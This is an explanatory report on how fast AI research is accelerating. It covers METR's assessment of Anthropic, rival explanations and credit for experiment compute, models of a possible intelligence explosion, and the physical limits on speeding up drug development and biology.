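METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI research and development has sped up at one company. A small team had access to the company from mid-August to late October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

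The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the company's best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in about 23 months at the old pace.

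Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The unreleased models' scores also make it harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz explains that one could argue this from public models alone.

| What the estimate uses | Acceleration | Progress in 12 months, in months at the old pace |
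|---|---|---|
| AECI, with internal models | 1.9 | 23 |
| AECI, before the latest internal models | about 1.7 | about 20 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | about 24 (16 to 36) |

The result isn't firm, since it can fall to 1.1 under other reasonable choices, although most of the alternatives still show a real acceleration. The figure of 1.4 also suggests that a doubling at Anthropic doesn't mean a doubling across the industry. All the estimates apply to well-specified tasks, such as those in benchmarks. Models may have improved more slowly at the vaguer work that fills much of a researcher's day.

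METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't follow the rest of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain what to make of it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. The 80% estimate is therefore an informed opinion, which deserves some weight because METR saw more than anyone else outside the company.

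METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic had invited the review and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold, which is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was not yet that large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of this assessment that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator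 in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. With an uncertainty as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, 1.97 cannot be distinguished from 2.

### A new training method, arriving late?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread on LessWrong that began in 2024, gives a rival explanation that does not depend on agents. In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast as before. The change came with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of it. The scores of Anthropic's models did not start rising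 about twice as fast until late 2025.

Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. So Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. This would also explain why the industry's best scores aren't now rising four times as fast as in early 2024, which is what a second doubling on top of the first would have produced.

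Epoch AI found a similar break in three of four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, but it suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration on any measure may reflect which skills developers have been training.

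The dates support nostalgebraist's explanation of the original break. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster around October 2025, but Claude still led under 1% of the company's research in February 2026, and until June OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. Agents can speed up research without leading it, but they seem unlikely to have caused most of a doubling that early. METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, and it applies its 80% figure only to the current acceleration.

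Fast progress in 2026 could be due to AI assistance or to a new training method, which can keep scores rising quickly for a long time, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. METR favours AI assistance as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted its reasons. If agents are the cause, Anthropic's progress should have sped up further during 2026 as they took on a larger share of the work. A better training method would more likely have produced a single change of pace followed by a steady climb, which is roughly how nostalgebraist reads the sparse public data.

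### How much faster are the researchers?

If METR is right about the cause, progress roughly doubled while code per person rose eightfold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this rise in progress implies a very large gain in researchers' productivity, even though it looks like a poor return on the extra code.

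In Cotra's argument, models improve through more training compute and better methods, and only the second has sped up. If better methods used to supply between half and two thirds of all progress, they must now arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

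A tenfold gain in this sense would be extraordinary, because researchers would get ten days of thinking, coding and meetings into each day. This is different from giving each researcher the equivalent of nine new colleagues, who would all need managing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the same idea as a trade. AI gives a fourfold gain if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to swap all of it for technical staff who could work four hours in every hour. In the post, Ryan Greenblatt called a gain of that size very unlikely.

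Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match shouldn't count for much. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticized the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. People who like a tool and use it all day may also notice the hours it saves more than the hours they spend correcting it. Kwa's estimate from the amount of code was only about 2.5 times.

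### Credit for the extra computing power

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely, because researchers who can write code for many more experiments will want to run them, and a sensible company would give them the chips.

Karthik Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for the pace of software progress, meaning how quickly researchers find better methods:

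pace ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is experiment compute. In this formula, one more unit of compute raises the pace by an amount proportional to (L/C)^0.55, so an extra chip is more valuable when there is more labour to use it. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, an extra chip is more valuable than before until C has also grown K times. So if chips cost the same as before, the company should multiply its experiment compute by K.

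The pace then rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is simply K. With K equal to 2, the labour multiplies the pace by 1.46 and the compute by 1.37, and together they double it. Because the two effects multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit by the exponents, with 55% for AI's direct contribution to labour and 45% for compute. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same way gives

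AI: 0.55 × 80% = 44%

experiment compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%

The remaining 20% belongs to whatever else METR had in mind.

METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can run many more small experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, also mentions an Anthropic researcher who felt held back by ideas and compute but no longer by code, as one would expect if agents had made extra chips more useful.

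AI's share would be higher if the company had good reason to expand its compute less, or was slow to expand it. The table shows how much would have to change.

| Assumption | AI's share of the gain from AI and compute together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows in step with productivity | 55% | 44% |
| Each doubling of compute makes the next chip 2.5 times as costly | about 80% | about 64% |
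| Company makes under a third of the ideal adjustment | about 80% | about 64% |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.9, compute 0.1 | 90% | 72% |
| No extra compute | 100% | 80% |

Rising costs are the most plausible of these exceptions. Anthropic can get more compute for experiments by buying scarce chips, or by diverting them from customers and from training its next model, and each additional chip costs more than the last. But a 2.5-fold rise with every doubling is steep. Tadepalli also finds that if labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost of an additional chip quadruples with each doubling.

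Slow adjustment seems less likely, given how quickly OpenAI moved its chips in August. According to its September disclosure, the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2% in the week after new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. Researchers moved to other models quickly enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Those chips were already used for research, so taking chips from paying customers would be harder, but Anthropic had a year to do it.

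Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each roughly in proportion to what it contributes, exponents split 90 to 10 in favour of labour are far from correct.

Apart from these exceptions, Tadepalli's calculation depends on the assumption that experiment compute has grown faster than it used to, because steady growth can't explain a change of pace. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This leaves plenty of room for more experiments, but the figure includes training and serving customers, and spending was already growing fast before October 2025. If experiment compute used to quadruple every year, it would have had to grow about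 eightfold in the past year for the calculation to hold with K equal to 2. The public figures don't show whether it did.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth having, the whole 80% is attributable to AI. But if a regulator froze experiment compute without restricting the agents, Anthropic would keep only the part that comes from labour. Tadepalli's division is more useful for estimating the effect of such a freeze, and he sees it as a reason to favour rules that restrict research compute.

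If compute grew in step with productivity, researchers would need to be only two to three times as productive for better methods to arrive two to three times as fast, instead of Cotra's four to nine. That is close to Kwa's estimate and easier to believe than 12. Anthropic's proposal to publish how it allocates computing power could help to settle whether compute did grow this way, if the figures list experiments separately and go back to before October 2025.

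## Can automated AI research keep accelerating?

Anthropic's models may now be improving twice as fast as before, but one increase in speed doesn't mean others will follow. Some researchers expect a long series of increases, because AI research can improve the AI systems that carry it out. Each advance would help produce the next, and years of progress could happen in months. They call this an "intelligence explosion". But good ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes computing power and time.

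### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million AI researchers, and those researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The company can now run two million researchers on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. If they find a better training method instead, the company can train a more capable model and have a million better researchers. Either way, research effort grows without new chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements like these because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to manufacture.

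The first AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. To reach 20 million, OpenAI would have to stop serving customers, and AI systems as good as top researchers would have to cost no more to run than today's models.

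Replacing thousands of people with millions of AI systems would cause a one-time jump in research effort, and the feedback loop would add to that jump. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency improvements, the AI workforce could grow another hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Harder ideas

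A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling sharply across the industries, products and firms it studied. The density of computer chips, for example, has kept doubling, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

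Economists compare the two effects using the returns to research effort, or r. This is the number of times a technology's level doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the technology four times as good.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their number grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Each time the software doubles in quality, there are twice as many researchers. In the simplest case, where twice the effort means twice the pace, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

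| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Researchers, compared with the last doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Progress continues in all three cases, but it speeds up only if r is above one. Even then it can't speed up forever, because r will fall as the software approaches physical limits.

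Progress could also be extraordinarily fast for some years even if r is low. Suppose the last doubling before automation took ten years, and the jump to millions of AI researchers cut the next one to 12 months. All four doublings in the bottom row would still take less time than the last one people achieved by themselves.

### Estimating r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured output by how quickly better methods reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, and input by the number of people publishing papers in the area. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2, and the estimate for computer vision was 1.3, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.1. The interval for reinforcement learning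 was 0.4 to 2.7. On this evidence, r is probably above one, but two of the three intervals include values well below one.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, effort doubled about 1.7 times a year and efficiency about 1.6 times. That puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

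Counting authors misses contributors from neighbouring fields. The second method similarly misses the academic research that OpenAI builds on, which appears in neither its staff count nor its budget. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

Growth in computing power over the same years, by contrast, may have inflated estimates of r. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so part of its benefit came from having more chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips would not grow.

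The estimates may also measure the wrong gains. They are based on how efficiently a model can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on how efficiently a model runs.

### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else limited it. The estimates average 1.40 for λ, the effect of adding researchers, and 1.01 for β, how fast ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues' formula, r = λ/β, gives an r of about 1.4.

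Each time the software doubles in quality, progress becomes 2^(λ−β), or about 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 8.5 doublings, the pace is ten times what it was at the start. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues round up to nine doublings and add up the time:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

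A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers. It also depends heavily on the exponents. The rate of acceleration comes from the difference between λ and β, whereas r is their ratio. Ho and Whitfill warn that their data don't give good estimates of the two exponents separately. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

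| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.4 | 32 months | 130,000-fold |
| 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 5 years | 10-billion-fold |

Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but nearly doubles the time. The software improvement required, shown in the last column, may be the more serious problem. Nobody knows how much better AI software can get on the same chips, but a ten-billion-fold improvement is a lot to expect. If improvement stopped short of that, progress would never reach ten times its present pace.

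### Experiments need chips too

The discussion so far has assumed that AI researchers need chips only to run on. They also need computing power for experiments, and if the company adds no chips, each researcher gets less of it as their number grows. Ho and Whitfill adjust for this in a simple way. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, as in their second method, AI researchers can increase only the other third, which cuts the effective value of r to a third of the original estimate. For language models it drops from 1.9 to 0.6, and the other values also end up below one, so on these figures the acceleration would fade.

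This allowance assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute equals one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, chips became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that would suggest the two can substitute for each other.

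Their first estimate of the elasticity, which uses total computing power, is 2.58. With an elasticity that high, many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. Their second estimate, which counts only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

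The same history can suggest either that computing power substitutes well for researchers or that it doesn't. Suppose, hypothetically, that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company gives each researcher 400 times as much of it. Computing then seems to be an excellent substitute for researchers, with an elasticity of about 2.6. But suppose the company's largest model also needs 400 times as much computing power as before. A full-size experiment now costs 40 times as much relative to wages, yet the company still runs as many per researcher as it used to, as it would if its researchers couldn't do without them.

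Which estimate is more accurate therefore depends on whether researchers have to test an idea at nearly full size to find out if it works. Whitfill and Wu leave this open. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. An error in this assumption would especially affect the second estimate, because the assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance.

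Even with an elasticity below one, research could speed up a lot before the shortage of chips stopped the acceleration. In Tom Davidson's example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where the elasticity is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the maximum speed-up falls to 4 times at an elasticity of two thirds and 2 times at a half. A company that is short of researchers today would have more to gain than these figures suggest.

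The research organisation Forethought (2025) interviewed five current and former researchers at leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* It asked them to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers' estimates of the speed-up in AI progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit.

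They disagreed widely within that range. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five, while another thought 60 years of progress could happen in three. One said that removing every bug would speed up experiments by 5%, and two others said by two to five times. The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents could do much research, and the five came from the interviewers' own professional networks.

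Still, their answers fit Ho and Whitfill's allowance for compute quite well. If labour contributes a third of research effort, 900 times as much labour multiplies the pace by the cube root of 900, or about ten. In the same calculation, r is below one, so the researchers could be right to expect a roughly tenfold jump, and progress could still slow down afterwards.

Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organisations have enough chips to run this test at full size.

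Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can produce some of their own training material in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. AI research may suit this approach better than biology, because agents can often quickly test whether a change helped.

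### More copies or more abilities?

Most estimates of r treat a better AI system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this assumption by separating progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much research they do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

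An explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them. Each kind of progress has its own r, and the lower r determines whether research keeps accelerating.

Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. These estimates give an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

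Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. More than half of the growth in horizons came from extra computing power, which wouldn't be assured in an explosion driven by software. Excluding that part of the growth, Tadepalli gets an r of 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

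Both values were above one in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. As Tadepalli says, that figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Better data on efficiency would also help the most, because explosions almost never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

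The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that task length is a good measure of difficulty. Choosing a research direction may take an expert only an hour and still be beyond an AI system that can write code for a week. The model also leaves out experiment compute. Even if AI labour could replace human labour fast enough, which is the question the model addresses, a shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent an explosion.

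In the model, research can accelerate sharply without AI taking over every task, and people's share of the work shrinks but never reaches zero. METR made a similar point in its May review of Anthropic's risk report, criticising the report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### How quickly can one model build the next?

Chan and colleagues' formula treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped find the next one. In practice, AI researchers have to develop an improvement, test it and often train a new model before they benefit from it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the "generation time" and shows that it makes a large difference.

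When r is above one, the continuous formula predicts that AI software will become infinitely good by a certain date. Few if any researchers take this literally, but many use the formula to describe the years before that date. Ord proves that growth of this kind requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If no round can take less than a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, and each brings only a finite gain. Progress could still be faster than exponential if the improvement factor grew with each generation.

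Training time is a problem for the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate. At that pace, the software would double in quality about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If progress came only from newly trained models, each one would have to be about 100 times as good as its predecessor. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training, or by finding ways to train the next one faster. Some advances, such as a cheaper way to run an existing model, don't require a new model. How much of the delay these methods can avoid is unknown.

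Ord thinks growth is more likely to speed up as AI takes over the research and shortens each round, then level off at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get much shorter. Much later, it would slow down as the software approached its limits. Trammell's ceiling on parallel work could also leave progress fast but steady.

We couldn't tell from early data which course we were on. If an AI system's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would clearly be accelerating, but the pattern could continue indefinitely without ever reaching infinity. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds were still getting shorter.

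Chan and colleagues believe that the gains from AI in research are still too small to set off an explosion, but are probably approaching the level needed. They tentatively extend the trend in time horizons and expect that by mid-2028, AI systems will be able to complete research projects that take people several months.

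## How far can research that needs physical experiments be sped up?

AI researchers can test many of their ideas on computers, but a biologist who wants to know whether a gene protects nerve cells has to grow the cells first. The cells grow no faster when an AI system runs the experiment.

Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, so an experiment that needs several generations takes a week or more. To find out whether a drug makes mice live longer, researchers have to wait two or three years for the untreated mice to die. Engineers can heat a new material to make it age sooner, but they need evidence that heat does the same damage as time. Trials in patients are usually the slowest, because a trial can't show that a drug prevents heart attacks until enough people without the drug have had one. Amodei estimates that experiments typically take days or weeks in cells, months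 or more in animals, and years in people, or decades when a study follows long-term outcomes.

These waits matter most when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a cell experiment takes two weeks, and researchers need another week to interpret the results and plan the next one. They can do about 17 rounds a year. If AI did the thinking instantly, they could do 26, a speed-up of 1.5. They would learn more from each round if they ran a thousand dishes at once, but each round would still take two weeks.

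### One drug, from idea to approval

The table takes the typical time for each stage from a 2010 model of drug development by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The shares of each stage's time spent on thinking, analysis and paperwork are assumptions.

| Stage | Usual time, in years | Share spent on thinking | Time left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | 50% | 2.25 |
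| Safety tests, mostly in animals | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Phase II trial, for signs that the drug works | 2.5 | 20% | 2 |
| Phase III trial, in many more patients | 2.5 | 20% | 2 |
| Application and approval | 1.5 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Total | 13.5 | | about 8.9 |

If all the thinking took no time, drug development would be about 4.6 years shorter, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Other assumptions give similar results. Even if finding the molecule and getting it approved took no time, the tests and trials would still take 7.5 years, which limits the speed-up to 1.8 times.

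The model starts once a company knows which part of the body's chemistry it wants to change. Reaching that point can take much longer. According to R&D World, Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of Novo Nordisk was among the scientists who spent more than three decades turning the biology of GLP-1, a gut hormone, into the drug Ozempic. AI might save a larger share of those early decades if scientists spent much of them on wrong ideas.

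### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five things that would hold back progress even if intelligence were plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, including cells, machines and conversations with people. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. The third is the inherent complexity of some systems. Even a very powerful AI could predict the paths of three bodies moving under each other's gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The fourth is human rules and habits, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials. The fifth is physical law, which sets a minimum energy for computation, among other things.

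Amodei expects AI systems to find ways around most of these limits over time, but not around physical laws. They could develop cell experiments that replace slower animal ones, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve how clinical trials are run.

His forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years depends on AI making major discoveries faster. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, partly because the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into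 a general tool. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

The argument about skill is reasonable, and Amodei adds that many of the successful projects were small and poorly supported, so money can't be the whole explanation. The CRISPR example is weaker because we know only in hindsight that the idea was worth following up. We don't know how many equally promising ideas would have led nowhere, and AI systems would have to test those too.

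Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. A fixed delay explains the difference. If every advance needs five successive experiments of three months each, no project can finish within a year, however many are running, but thousands could finish over ten years.

At 13.5 years per drug, researchers could develop about seven drugs in succession in a century, each building on what they learned from the one before. To fit seven into ten years, as the forecast requires, each would have to take about 1.4 years. Amodei assumes roughly a year per drug, with a few tries. But if thinking were instant and trials took as long as they do today, each drug would take about 8.9 years, and only one could be finished in the decade. The forecast therefore seems more plausible for biological knowledge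 than for proven treatments, because researchers can start using a new microscope or gene-editing tool without waiting for a trial.

### Could trials be much shorter?

Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of patients a trial needs in each of two groups:

patients per group ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' results, a measure of how much those results vary. The formula gives the number of patients a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, but a drug four times as effective needs only 25, and a company can recruit 50 patients much sooner than 800.

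Amodei's main example of how research could be sped up is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. These vaccines were unusually well suited to a fast trial because they were very effective and the disease was spreading quickly, so enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within months.

A drug's strong effect can shorten parts of a trial, but not the search for rare or delayed side effects. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a harm appears only after five years, researchers have to follow patients for that long. People with a fatal disease may accept uncertainty about side effects, but it is harder to justify for a pill that healthy people would take for decades. Amodei recognises a similar problem with drugs against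 ageing, and hopes for reliable early signs in the body that could replace years of waiting.

### Choosing better experiments

AI could also help researchers waste fewer experiments. In the Eli Lilly model, about 12% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, so a company runs more than eight sets of trials, many of them cut short, for every success. If AI could pick drugs that were twice as likely to succeed, the same trials would produce twice as many treatments, though each would still take as long to reach patients.

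Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an encouraging example. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's system of AI agents, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. The sample is tiny, though, and if two of the five drugs work, there is a 30% chance that both will be among Co-Scientist's three by luck alone.

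Clinical trials of drugs discovered with AI provide a little more evidence. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 such drugs (88%) had passed Phase I and 4 of 10 (40%) had passed Phase II. The Eli Lilly model assumes 54% and 34%. If the higher Phase I rate held and later stages stayed the same, the share of drugs entering trials that reach the market would rise from about 12% to 19%. But Phase I mainly tests safety. Phase II tests whether the drugs work, which is more important, and with only ten results the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

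AI has saved time before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine says it took 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. That is three years less than in the Eli Lilly model, and saving three years would make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. In a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres with a placebo. This is promising, but larger trials have to confirm it.

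Better individual choices could also narrow the range of topics scientists study. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, describes an analysis of 41 million research papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may simply be more likely to adopt AI. Still, about half the researchers in the Google and MIT survey that Gamble discusses said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A shift toward fewer topics and safer projects would be a problem for Amodei's forecast, which depends on unusual ideas that most scientists overlook.

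### Simulations and parallel trials

A good simulation can replace an experiment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes "virtual cell" models, which are meant to predict how cells will respond to drugs and genetic changes without laboratory work. Even an imperfect model could save much of that work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a simulation passes 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. It would pass 9 good candidates and 99 bad ones, so the laboratory would test 108 drugs instead of 1,000 and miss one that works.

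But the simulation has to be trained on measurements, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these become harder to get as experiments grow larger and more complex. *Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' response to Amodei's essay, reaches a similar conclusion about research on cells. To fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, biologists would need much faster experiments and better datasets. Simulation could eventually make up for slow experiments, but researchers would probably have to run many of them first.

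Testing many drugs in parallel trials avoids some of the wait, but the supply of patients then becomes the limit. Ten separate trials with 400 people in each of two groups need 8,000 volunteers. If all ten drugs share one comparison group, they need 4,400. Parallel testing helps with common diseases, but a rare disease may not have enough patients for even two trials. Researchers also can't test a drug in parallel with an earlier trial if its design depends on that trial's result.

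### Laboratories run by robots

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments, and software may also choose them. The robots can work day and night and start each experiment as soon as the last one ends. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which the AI model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. The tests took only six rounds, so most of the speed came from running thousands of them at once.

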